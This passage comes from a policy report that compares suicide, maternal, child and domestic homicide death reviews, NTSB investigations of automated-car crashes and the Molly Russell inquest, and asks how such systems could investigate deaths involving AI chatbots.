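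Finally, the researchers had patient numbers for only about one year and used them for the whole decade. If a service had fewer patients by the end, its suicide rate would seem to have fallen even if each patient's risk had not changed.

One way to test whether a recommendation worked is to see whether deaths fell among the patients it was meant to help. While and colleagues did this for several of them, with mixed results:

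| Recommendation | Patients it was meant to help | Suicides per 10,000 a year, before | After | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer ward fixtures | Hospital in-patients | 15.66 | 11.98 | Yes |
| 24-hour crisis team | Patients in the community | 9.26 | 8.91 | No |
| Dual diagnosis policy | Patients with a dual diagnosis | 2.35 | 2.27 | No |
| Follow-up within seven days | Patients in their first week out of hospital | 0.36 | 0.31 | No |
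| Follow-up within seven days | Patients in their first three months out of hospital | 2.48 | 1.95 | Yes |

Two of the clearest falls in the overall death rate followed the introduction of crisis teams and dual diagnosis policies, but the rate didn't clearly fall among the patients each was mainly meant to help. This makes it more likely that something else explains at least part of those falls. The evidence that safer wards reduced deaths is stronger, because deaths fell where the hazard had been. But the in-patient rate also fell by a similar amount after crisis teams opened, which happened at around the same time as the ward changes. Crisis teams treat some people who would otherwise go into hospital, so they may have changed which patients were on the wards.

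Louis Appleby, who directs the Inquiry and co-wrote the paper, was the government's national director for mental health from 2000 to 2010, as the paper discloses. He was therefore helping to evaluate his own team's advice and a period of reform he had helped to lead.

A follow-up, *Mental health service changes, organisational factors, and patient suicide in England* (2016), extended the analysis to 2012. It covered 16 changes to services, and Medical Xpress (2016) reported that 94% of services had made at least ten of them by the end of the study period. In the University of Manchester's *Improvements in NHS mental health care in England*, Appleby said that services with low staff turnover, and those that reviewed suicides with families, had lower suicide rates. He thought this suggested that "healthy, learning organisations may also be safer". If so, some of the apparent effect of particular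 recommendations may have come from services being well run.

The study makes it plausible that the Inquiry's advice prevented deaths, but doesn't show how many or which advice was responsible. It is still much better evidence than anyone has for PFD reports, because the researchers knew who had adopted which advice and when, and how many patients were at risk.

The Inquiry has also kept reviewing deaths after services made required changes, which allowed it to notice a possible problem with early follow-up. England now requires services to follow up patients within 72 hours of leaving hospital. Appleby and colleagues found that deaths in the first week used to peak on days three and five, but in 2020–2023 they peaked on days four and six. They worry that early follow-up has postponed some deaths instead of preventing them. The numbers are small, with about 20 deaths on each of the later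 peak days over the four years.

### Mothers, children and victims of domestic homicide

The UK's confidential enquiry into maternal deaths began earlier, in England and Wales in 1952. Specialists read the anonymised records of women who died during pregnancy or in the year after it. One of the enquiry's best-known successes is a fall in deaths from blood clots, from 41 in 2003–2005 to 18 in 2006–2008, after the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists issued guidance on preventing clots in 2004. This is another before-and-after comparison, but the fall is large, and doctors had good reason to expect the treatment to work.

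*MBRRACE 2026* (Creaby-Attwood, 2026) reports that the government aimed to halve maternal deaths in England by 2025, but that the UK's maternal death rate rose in 2022–24. This rise does not mean the enquiry has failed, because the enquiry can tell hospitals how to prevent a clot but has much less influence over poverty, women's health before pregnancy, or staffing in mental health services.

Child death reviews cover so many different causes that a single measure of success would mean little. In the United States, 49 states use a common data system with more than 2,500 variables, run by the National Center for Fatality Review and Prevention. The American Academy of Pediatrics' *Child Fatality Review* (2024) warns that data collection is still inconsistent because teams differ in their resources and their access to records. Some states are trying to fix this. North Carolina, for example,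 has required its local teams to use the common system since January 2026, according to NCDHHS's *Understanding Legislative Impacts to NC's Child Fatality Prevention System*.

Evaluations of these reviews often measure activity. For example, the American Academy of Pediatrics notes that 42 states reported in 2018 that they had used their review data to identify what raises or lowers children's risk of drowning. This count doesn't show whether fewer children drowned.

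Domestic homicide reviews have the weakest reputation. Since 2011, local partnerships of councils, police and health bodies in England and Wales have had to review killings by partners, former partners, relatives or members of the same household. An independent chair leads each review, which normally ends in a published report with an action plan. Critics complain that the reports keep making the same recommendations. When the Home Office analysed 40 of the reports in 2016, it repeatedly found poor record-keeping, weak risk assessment and agencies that had not shared information.

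As with PFD reports, repetition alone does not prove that nobody acted. But the system made repetition likely, because each panel examined one killing and wrote to the agencies in its own area. For most of this period no national body checked whether those agencies had carried out their action plans, so nobody could say whether the advice was wrong or had not been followed.

### Why some recommendations changed practice

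The clearest difference is in how specific the committees' requests were. Some committees asked for a definite action, such as setting up a 24-hour crisis team or giving a particular drug to women at high risk of clots. Others asked for something vague, such as "improve communication between agencies", which an agency can claim to have done after a single training day.

It also mattered that the Inquiry's recommendations reached people who could act on them. They went into England's suicide prevention strategy, and the Inquiry's director held a senior government post. The NHS could pay for crisis teams and introduce them nationally. A domestic homicide review has no comparable way to make a police force elsewhere in the country change its procedures.

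The Inquiry also surveyed every service about what it had done. Without these surveys, While and colleagues could not have connected the falling suicide rate with anything the services did. But the services were reporting on themselves, and what staff do on a night shift may differ greatly from the written policy.

An AI committee would have one advantage over all of these, because a few developers serve most chatbot users. It could reach most users by writing to those few companies, whereas the Inquiry had to persuade 91 services. But it would have no authority over the companies and no money to offer them, and only they would know how many people had used each version of a chatbot. It would therefore need their cooperation and some way to check what they told it.

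### Whether anyone records chatbot use

England's child death forms already mention ChatGPT, but not where it would be most useful for suicides. DHSC's *Child death reporting form* (2026), issued in June, has a question about whether the family used online support from outside the NHS, such as "ChatGPT/other AI tools", social media or parenting forums, for advice on the child's final illness. This could identify parents who followed a chatbot's advice about a sick baby, but it would not show that a teenager had been confiding in a chatbot.

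The separate form for suicide and self-harm, DHSC's *Supplementary reporting form* (2026), has no question about chatbots. Someone filling it in could mention one under mental health apps, involvement with the internet, or "other" social media. They could also name one when answering the question about who the child had told about suicidal thoughts. Different people might therefore record a chatbot in different places, or leave it out.

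DHSC recently had a chance to change this. Since its *Supplementary reporting form* (2024), it has added a box for children who were carers for a family member to the list of possible factors, but it has not changed the online questions.

Professionals can raise urgent concerns more quickly through the "case alert" on the main reporting form, which lets them tell the national database about a danger and name the product and brand. The January 2024 version, available as the Thirlwall Inquiry's *Child Death Review Reporting Form* (2024), gave examples such as medical equipment, medicines and cot products. The 2026 version adds online challenges and other social media issues. A professional who had read a worrying chat log could use the alert now, but nothing on the form would prompt them to do so.

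The National Confidential Inquiry has asked clinicians about patients' suicide-related internet use since 2011, and the answers show how such a question can fail. Bojanić, Turnbull and colleagues found that clinicians ticked "not known" for 43% of patients and recorded such use in 8% of the rest. By contrast, *Exploring Suicide-Related Internet Use Among Suicidal Mental Health Patients* (Bojanić, Hunt and colleagues, 2025) found it in 75% of 696 living patients with recent suicidal thoughts or behaviour who answered an anonymous online survey.

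The two figures are not directly comparable, because one is about people who died and the other is about living volunteers, who may have joined the survey because the subject was familiar to them. But some of the gap is probably due to clinicians not knowing about their patients' suicide-related internet use. *Suicide-related internet use of mental health patients* reports interviews with twelve clinicians, who rarely raised the subject with patients even though they thought it important. The team that runs the National Child Mortality Database says that clinicians in England's child death reviews often feel that concerns about the internet fall outside their remit.

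The Inquiry would also miss many relevant deaths. Its questionnaire goes to clinicians, so it covers only the 26% of people who had recently been mental health patients. Someone who talked to a chatbot because they could not get an appointment would probably be among the other 74%.

The Inquiry is also slow. Its 2026 report covers deaths only up to 2023, and ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Since April 2024 the Inquiry has asked clinicians throughout England to report suspected suicides, and any related internet use, without waiting for an inquest, but only for in-patients and people who left hospital in the previous two weeks. This reporting also appears incomplete. Clinicians reported 25 in-patient deaths in the first eleven months of 2025, while the Inquiry estimates that there were 66 across the UK in 2023.

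Campaigners have so far concentrated on regulating chatbots. *AI Chatbots Policy Briefing* (2026), by the suicide prevention charity Samaritans, calls for clearer law and for guidance from the regulator Ofcom, but does not ask death reviews to record chatbot use. In North Carolina, ABC11's *1 child dies by suicide every week in NC, data shows* describes a state committee discussing the influence of social media, and quotes a youth advocate who was also worried about AI companions. The article mentions no proposal to add a question about chatbots to death review forms.

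### What a form would need to ask

Researchers can recover some information without a dedicated question. Ananthasubramaniam, Thulin and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Online Activities Contributing to Suicide Mortality among Youth*, identified twelve types of online activity in 29,124 written summaries of American death investigations. But this works only if the investigator looked for online activity and wrote it down. If a summary doesn't mention a chatbot, the person may never have used one, or nobody may have checked their phone.

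A useful set of questions could be short:

1. Did the person use an AI chatbot in the year before they died? The possible answers should be "yes", "no, after someone checked their devices or accounts", and "nobody checked".
2. Which product was it, and when did they last use it?
3. Did they discuss suicide, self-harm, or the illness or medicines involved in the death?
4. Has anybody secured the full chat log, and who has it?

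The third answer to the first question is the most important. With only "yes", "no" and "not known", a reviewer who has not checked for chatbot use may tick "no", and the database will then understate it. The fourth question would help even if the reviewers never read the log, because it would prompt someone to save it.

The form should not include a question about whether the chatbot caused the death. Most of the clinicians and social workers filling it in would be guessing, and the panel can consider the question later, when it reviews the whole case.

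A count of "yes" answers would not show that chatbots are dangerous, either. Samaritans cites a survey in which 37% of British adults had used a chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. If 37% of adults who died by suicide had done the same, their rate of use would match that of the general population. Even a higher figure could just mean that people in distress look for help wherever they can find it. Researchers would need to compare the people who died with living people of similar age and mental health. The Inquiry's internet study could not do this because it compared patients who had died with other patients who had died.

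The count could help developers decide what to investigate. If ten deaths involved the same product and the same failure appeared in the logs, its developer would have a specific failure to reproduce and fix, even if nobody could say how many of the ten people would otherwise have lived.

### Confidentiality and publication

Committees promise confidentiality mainly so that people will be honest. The clinicians who fill in the Inquiry's questionnaires describe their own care of a patient who died. In 81% of cases, they said they had judged the immediate risk of suicide to be low or absent at the last contact. They might have been more guarded if they had expected the family's lawyer to read the answer. The Inquiry has consistently got at least 95% of its questionnaires back, according to While and colleagues. This suggests that clinicians trust it, but it doesn't show that every answer is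 candid.

The drawback is that outsiders must trust much of what the committee says without being able to check it. A study by While and colleagues reported results for groups of services without naming any, so patients could not find out whether their local service had adopted few recommendations.

Some American bodies publish more. Kentucky's Child Fatality and Near Fatality External Review Panel (2026) publishes a table of individual cases, identified by number. The table gives the family's circumstances, the panel's findings and whether the panel thought the death was potentially preventable, so an outsider can check whether the panel treats similar cases alike. The National Center for Fatality Review and Prevention has been more cautious. In December 2025 it opened public dashboards that combine over 175,000 reviews from 40 states, according to the State of Oregon's copy of *Fatality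 Review Team News December 2025*. The dashboards show national patterns but not how a panel reached a particular conclusion.

For deaths involving AI, a committee could keep the people confidential and still name the product. The main difficulty is that confidentiality is harder to protect when there are few deaths. If only one teenager in a county died by suicide that year, publishing the product's name could tell neighbours what the teenager had been using. Publishing national totals instead would mostly avoid this. The totals should appear alongside the number of people who use each product, because otherwise the most popular chatbot will look like the most dangerous.

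Confidentiality might also persuade developers to cooperate, since a company facing lawsuits may be more willing to explain a failure to a closed committee than in a public letter. But if the committee could not describe the failure publicly, other developers would not know to look for it, and outsiders could not tell whether the company had fixed it. It would be better to keep the case records confidential and publish the recommendations, along with what each company did about them.

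Whether outsiders can tell what a company changed in response to recommendations depends on how it reports its progress. Rhode Island DCYF's *Office of the Child Advocate 2025 Child Fatality Report Recommendations Progress* (2026) describes the child welfare department's response to 56 recommendations. It puts 41 of them in a single category for work that is "in process" or covered by an existing policy, practice or resource. A reader cannot tell how many of the 41 led the department to do anything new.

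## Crash investigations of automated cars

The NTSB, the US transport safety board, has investigated deaths involving software for longer than any other public body. Since 2016 its cases have included cars that steer and brake for themselves. Its investigators can often establish what a car's software did second by second, far more than coroners or review committees usually learn about a chatbot. But the NTSB cannot order anyone to change a product. Uber fixed many of the faults behind a 2018 death before the NTSB published its report, while Tesla left the recommendations from an earlier death unanswered for years.

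### How the NTSB works

The NTSB does not regulate cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets vehicle safety standards and can order recalls, and the states regulate driving on their roads. The NTSB can criticise these regulators without having to defend earlier decisions of its own. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its report on the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, found fault with both NHTSA and the state, and the board's vice chairman added that it was "time for NHTSA to live up to its stated goals".

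Organisations that can help establish the facts become "parties" to an investigation. Uber, Volvo and Arizona's transport department were parties in the Tempe case. In a later case in San Antonio, the NTSB named Ford and the city's police as parties. The parties' engineers explain data that outsiders would struggle to interpret, but they have no vote on the cause.

A company could steer investigators towards a flattering explanation. In Tempe, the investigators could check much of what they were told. They compared Uber's data with recordings from Volvo's own equipment, and records from a streaming service contradicted the safety driver's account of what she had been doing. A party can also lose its place in an investigation if it publishes its own version of events too early, as happened to Tesla in 2018, according to SlashGear's *Tesla's Autopilot And NHTSA's Investigations Just Got Blasted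 By The NTSB*.

Federal law bars the use of an NTSB report in a lawsuit for damages, so companies have less reason to withhold information from investigators. The ban covers the board's conclusions but not its investigators' factual reports, which families can use in court. The NTSB released more than 400 pages of evidence on the Tempe crash two weeks before it ruled on the cause, as Fortune (2019) reported.

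When the NTSB makes a recommendation, its staff grade the reply as acceptable or unacceptable and decide when to close the recommendation. Recipients care enough about the grades to ask for particular ones, as NHTSA (2020) did in its reply to one set of recommendations. However, only the US transport secretary is legally required to reply, so a carmaker can lawfully ignore the NTSB, unlike a company that receives a PFD report. The NTSB's advantage is that someone with technical knowledge reads the reply and publishes a judgment on it.

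### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a wide road in Tempe. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The NTSB reconstructed what happened next from the car's data:

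| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | What it predicted, and what the car did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path. The car continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately not moving and travelling along the next lane |
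| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, but partly in the car's lane. The software planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, with no room left to steer around her. The software held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path. The software sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

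The sensors tracked Herzberg throughout, but the software could not predict her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object with no history of movement. It also never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

After the software recognised an emergency, two other design choices prevented it from braking hard. Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so it had programmed a one-second delay, during which the software checked the hazard and the safety driver could take over. Uber had also limited how hard the software could brake. If braking within that limit could not prevent a collision, the software would not brake hard just to make the collision less severe.

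The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians, but that system switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo thought that the two systems' radars would interfere and that the brakes could not handle conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. In the simulations, its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Although the simulations assumed perfect sensors and Volvo had an interest in the result, the margin is large.

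That left the safety driver to intervene, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked up about a second before the impact. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software in control. People find it hard to keep watching a machine that nearly always works, which the NTSB calls "automation complacency".

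Uber had made it harder for anyone to notice the problem. It had no safety division, and a few months before the crash it had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. It had cameras pointing at its drivers but rarely checked the footage, even though its few checks had caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy in under a year.

### One probable cause and several contributing factors

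The NTSB ruled that the "probable cause" was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the software. It said contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of drivers, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

The distinction does not match the one between but-for and contributory causes. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Volvo's simulation suggests that leaving its braking system on would probably also have prevented the crash, and a simulation by Uber implicated the driving software. On this evidence, all three could have been but-for causes, but the NTSB singled out the driver.

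This choice affects whom people blame. Prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The contributing factors were more useful for preventing another death. All six of the NTSB's recommendations went to organisations.

### What Uber changed before the report

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test a week later. Uber resumed testing in December 2018, 11 months before the NTSB's report, but only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph.

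By then Uber had dealt with most of the faults in the table. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber had removed the one-second delay, and the software now braked hard even when that could only make a collision less severe. Uber had also changed the frequency of its radars so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. Each car again carried two people, and a camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds.

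Uber then simulated the crash with its newer software. The car identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. Uber ran this test itself, on the case it had been working to fix, so the result is weak evidence of how the car would have handled a different pedestrian.

The NTSB deserves only part of the credit for Uber's changes. Its investigators told Uber about safety problems in meetings during the investigation, but Uber had also commissioned internal and external reviews, and it could not test in Arizona while its suspension lasted. Still, Uber did not have to wait 20 months for a report to learn what had gone wrong, so it could start making changes sooner than a developer that first hears of a fault at the end of an inquest.

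The report's one recommendation to Uber was to finish setting up a formal system for managing safety. According to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, the board closed that recommendation in April 2024, after another company had bought Uber's self-driving division. The same list shows no closing date for the recommendations that NHTSA require companies testing automated cars to submit safety reports and then evaluate those reports.

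### Tesla and the unanswered recommendations

Tesla's Autopilot is a partial automation system, meaning that it steers and controls the car's speed while the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. In May 2016 a Tesla using it hit a truck's trailer near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the NTSB's report on the crash, mainly recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers prevent drivers from using such systems in conditions they were not designed for, and find a better way to check that drivers were paying attention. Carmakers had mostly checked this by sensing whether the driver was touching the wheel.

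Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo all replied, according to Consumer Reports, but Tesla did not. Transport Topics' *Tesla to Face Fresh Autopilot Scrutiny After Company Snubs NTSB* quotes an NTSB spokesman who said this was "not the norm", since most recipients reply within the 90 days the board allows.

In March 2018 Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, died when his Tesla steered into a highway barrier in Mountain View, California. Tesla said publicly that the crash could have happened only if he had not been paying attention. The NTSB found that Huang had relied too much on Autopilot and was distracted, probably by a game on his phone (CollisionWeek, 2020), but it also blamed Autopilot's limitations. According to The Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says*, Autopilot had steered towards the same spot days earlier, and Huang had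 corrected it in time.

When the NTSB ruled on the case in February 2020, Tesla had gone 882 days without formally answering the earlier recommendations (Duffy, 2020). The NTSB classified this as "Open—Unacceptable Response" and repeated the recommendations. In October 2021 its chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, complained in a letter to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that the company had still not replied after four years (Transport Topics, *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate*).

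Tesla said it had updated Autopilot to warn inattentive drivers more often, but it did not respond to the NTSB, so the agency could not judge whether the changes were enough.

A formal remedy came only through the regulator, NHTSA. The NTSB had recommended in 2020 that NHTSA examine Autopilot for defects, and NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021 after a series of crashes into stationary emergency vehicles. It eventually identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of Autopilot had apparently played a role. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars. A recall requires the manufacturer to file a public notice of a safety defect and fix it free of charge. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but sent out a software update with more warnings and stricter checks on drivers.

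The recall came more than six years after the NTSB had identified the problem, and it is unclear how much the NTSB's recommendations influenced NHTSA. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a second investigation into whether the update had worked, because updated cars were still crashing and drivers could undo part of the fix.

### The crash-reporting order

NHTSA cannot investigate crashes it does not know about. Since July 2021 it has required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated cars, under an instruction called Standing General Order 2021-01. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) explains the rules for partial automation. A company must report a crash if the system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash involved any of the following:

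- a death
- someone going to hospital
- a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user
- an airbag inflating
- a vehicle that needed towing

The company used to have one day to report the more serious crashes. Since June 2025, it has had five days from learning of any such crash. NHTSA publishes most of the reported information.

Companies must report a crash even if the automation had nothing to do with it. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces one such report from July 2026. A driver in Miami Beach made a U-turn and hit a cyclist, whose bicycle then slid into a stationary driverless car operated by Waymo. Waymo had to report the crash because the cyclist went to hospital. Such reports make the data harder to interpret, but requiring them means a company cannot leave out a crash because it has decided its product was not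 at fault.

The main weakness is that a company can report only the crashes it knows about. Ford filed 35 reports of crashes involving partial automation between July 2021 and December 2025. It learned of at least 16 of the crashes from the driver or the driver's representative, one from a search of social media and one because the NTSB asked about it. Ford said it learned of only two from data sent by the car, and the driver had also reported one of those. Ford's cars do not automatically notify the company when an airbag inflates.

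The NTSB concluded that NHTSA's data are probably incomplete and that manufacturers differ in how they find out about crashes. A company with better monitoring therefore tends to report more crashes, which makes its cars look more dangerous. The NTSB has recommended that NHTSA require new cars with partial automation to notify the manufacturer of any crash the manufacturer would have to report.

### Ford's BlueCruise

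The same report covers two crashes in early 2024 that involved BlueCruise, Ford's system for hands-free driving on highways. In San Antonio and Philadelphia, Fords travelling at more than 70 mph hit stationary vehicles without braking, and three people in those vehicles died. The NTSB found that the San Antonio driver was probably looking at the navigation screen. The Philadelphia driver had been drinking, was probably using a phone, and was driving about 27 mph over the limit. The NTSB (2026) concluded that both drivers had relied too much on the automation.

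BlueCruise uses a camera to track the driver's eyes, which goes beyond the steering-wheel checks that the NTSB criticised in 2017. But it warned drivers only after they had looked away for five continuous seconds, and a brief glance at the road restarted the count. It also could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held up in the driver's view of the road.

Ford had made a compromise over false alarms similar to Uber's. Above 65 mph, its cruise control did not slow down for vehicles that had been stationary since the sensors first detected them, because Ford worried that the car would brake suddenly for a sign or a bridge. The owner's manual did not mention this. Ford told the NTSB that it would not have expected its separate emergency braking to work reliably in conditions like these either.

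In a statement quoted by KVIA, Ford said that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that the company would seriously consider the recommendations. A system can work as designed and still contribute to a death if the design relies on people behaving better than they do. The recommendations to Ford cover only new vehicles, so Ford could follow them in full without changing the cars already on the road.

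The NTSB addressed its 2017 recommendations to six carmakers, and Ford was not one of them. Ford could have read the recommendations, but it was not asked to reply and no one was assessing its response. Recommendations addressed to particular companies can easily miss those that enter the market later.

### Waymo's recalls in 2026

Driverless taxis have no driver to blame. Waymo's recalls show that even a well-defined fault can be difficult to fix. By late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded 19 cases of Waymo's cars illegally passing stopped school buses. Waymo updated its software and filed a recall in December. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the violations known to NHTSA happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into why the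 fix had not been enough.

The NTSB is also investigating and has already found problems beyond software. In a January 2026 case described in The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), a car stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus's signals were on. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. The NTSB also found that the worker was in Michigan and five other vehicles had passed the same bus.

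Outsiders without the NTSB's powers learn much less. In February 2026 Senator Markey's office asked seven companies how often their remote staff intervene, and every one refused to say.

Waymo filed two more recalls in November 2026, which cover all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One recall followed a collision and concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that Waymo had finished the update for this problem before filing the recall. The other recall concerned cars entering closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo did not yet have a fix. California had barred Waymo's cars from freeways days earlier, and the company had then stopped using freeways nationwide. It had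 already recalled thousands of cars over freeway construction zones, according to *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* (CBS News).

Regulators acted on traffic violations and near misses in these recalls, none of which followed a death. Such events are far more common than deaths and so reveal a fault sooner. Investigators can also learn from a crash in which the car did much of what it should. When a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, the NTSB's early findings were that the car had detected the child and braked hard, according to Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026). The NTSB is still examining how well such cars anticipate a pedestrian's sudden movements.

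### What would work for chatbots

An investigator of chatbot deaths could adopt several of these practices. It could be independent of the regulator, publish the evidence and grade developers' replies to its recommendations. There are proposals for such a body. It would do better to list contributing factors without choosing a single probable cause. If it had to choose one after a suicide, it would probably name the person's illness, and the developer could then describe its own part as secondary.

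Public recalls, as used for cars, would also work for chatbots. When OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT in spring 2025, it chose what to publish about the fault. Under a recall system, it would have had to describe the fault and the fix in a public filing, and a regulator could have reopened the case if the fault came back.

The party system would also help, because only the developer can explain its safety flags or say which model produced a reply. But investigators would find it harder to check what the developer told them. In Tempe they had Volvo's recordings, street measurements and the streaming records. After a death involving a chatbot, only the company has records of how it handled the messages, so investigators would need the power to demand those records and to question staff.

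Ford did not always know that a crash had happened, and it lacked some of the data on the crashes it knew about. A chatbot developer normally has the whole conversation but may never learn that the user has died. If a reporting order applied only once the developer learned of a death, the developer would have a reason not to find out. Coroners or police would have to tell the developer, or tell the regulator directly.

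Car crashes differ most from deaths involving chatbots in how well investigators can test what would have happened otherwise. Volvo and Uber could simulate the Tempe crash because it lasted less than six seconds and Herzberg's path was known. A developer can feed an old conversation into a new model and compare the next reply, which is a good way to check whether a fault has been fixed. But if that reply differs, the developer can't use the rest of the log to show that the person would have lived, because the person might have answered differently, gone to bed or called a friend.

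Slow investigations would be a problem too. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects a preliminary report within 30 days of the start of an investigation, but the final one takes far longer. The BlueCruise report took about 25 months, and in that time a chatbot developer may have replaced its model several times. The preliminary report and the private meetings with the company would therefore matter more than the final report. Investigators would also have to be more careful about what they published, because a chat log, unlike a car's data on its route and speed, may contain things the person had told nobody else.

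## The Molly Russell and Luca Cella Walker inquests

In two English inquests, the court could see much of what a teenager had read on a screen before dying by suicide. Coroners rarely get such detailed evidence. Molly Russell, who was 14, had looked at large numbers of posts about depression and self-harm on Instagram and Pinterest. Luca Cella Walker, who was 16, had asked ChatGPT questions a few hours before he died. The coroner at Molly's inquest found that online content had contributed to her death and sent a prevention of future deaths (PFD) report to four technology companies. The coroner at Luca's inquest was worried about AI but reportedly thought he could not act.

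### How the court obtained Molly's data

Molly, who lived in Harrow in north-west London, died in November 2017. The senior coroner for north London, Andrew Walker, opened an inquest ten days after her death and finished it nearly five years later, on 30 September 2022. The average inquest now takes about seven months.

Obtaining the platforms' data caused some of this delay. According to Leigh Day's *Molly Russell’s family deeply disappointed by inquest adjournment* (2022), an article by the family's solicitors, Pinterest had disclosed full details of Molly's activity years earlier. Meta, which owns Instagram, argued that data protection prevented it from doing the same. At a preliminary hearing on 18 February 2022, the coroner ordered Meta to disclose what its algorithms had shown Molly, or how they had selected what to promote to her. The order also covered Meta's research and any posts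 from private accounts that she had saved or liked.

Within a month Meta handed over the equivalent of 36,000 pages, with redactions. The family's lawyers could not read it all before the April hearing, so the coroner postponed it until September. Merry Varney, one of the solicitors, said that Meta could have disclosed redacted material all along. Meta's quick compliance supports her claim. The order may have given Meta a legal basis for disclosure that it had lacked before, but in that case an earlier order would have saved the family years.

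The coroner asked for a list of posts and an explanation of how Instagram had chosen them, which let him examine what the product did as well as what Molly did. In a chatbot case, the equivalent would be asking for the model version and the safety flags along with the conversation.

### The testimony and the finding

In the six months before she died, Molly saved, shared or liked 16,300 posts on Instagram. About one in eight of them (2,100) related to depression, self-harm or suicide, according to *Molly's inquest*, a day-by-day account by the Molly Rose Foundation, the charity set up in her memory.

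Senior staff from both companies gave evidence in person. Judson Hoffman, Pinterest's head of community operations, apologised and admitted that the site had not been safe when Molly used it. LBC's *Boss admits Pinterest ‘not safe’ when Molly Russell used site* (2022) reported that he also conceded that content breaking Pinterest's rules on self-harm and suicide was probably still on the site. Fortune (2022) reported that Elizabeth Lagone, Meta's head of health and wellbeing, maintained that the content Molly had seen on Instagram was safe, but expressed regret that some of it had broken the company's policies. An expert witness, Dr Venugopal, told the court that the material was not safe.

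ITV News' *Molly Russell inquest* (2022) reports that the coroner himself asked Lagone what gave a business the right to decide which material to put before children. She replied that Meta worked closely with experts. A coroner cannot use a PFD report to demand an immediate answer from a company in this way.

The coroner concluded that Molly had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of on-line content", rather than recording a simple conclusion of suicide. In his *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths*, he wrote that Molly already had a depressive illness and that the platforms' algorithms sometimes gave her binges of images, videos and text, including some that she had not requested. Some of the content romanticised self-harm or discouraged her from talking to people who might have helped. He thought it likely that this material had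 harmed her mental health and "contributed to her death in a more than minimal way".

This finding of contributory cause leaves open whether Molly would have lived if she had never used Instagram. The platforms chose to show her posts she had not requested. This weakens the objection that depressed teenagers look for depressing material, and that the posts could therefore be a symptom of her illness rather than a cause of harm. But the coroner relied on one girl's records and an expert's opinion, and had no comparison with similar teenagers who had seen less of this content. That was enough for an inquest, which has to decide what probably happened to one person, but it can't be used to estimate how many other deaths such content contributes to.

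### Six concerns and five replies

The coroner sent his PFD report on 13 October 2022 to the government's culture department, Meta, Pinterest, Snap (which runs Snapchat) and Twitter. It raised six concerns:

1. The platforms did not separate children from adults.
2. They did not verify users' ages at sign-up.
3. They did not control content according to age.
4. They used algorithms to provide content together with adverts.
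5. Parents could not see or control what their child viewed.
6. Parents could not link their own account to the child's to monitor it.

He also asked the government to consider new legislation and an independent regulator, and suggested that the companies might regulate themselves in the meantime.

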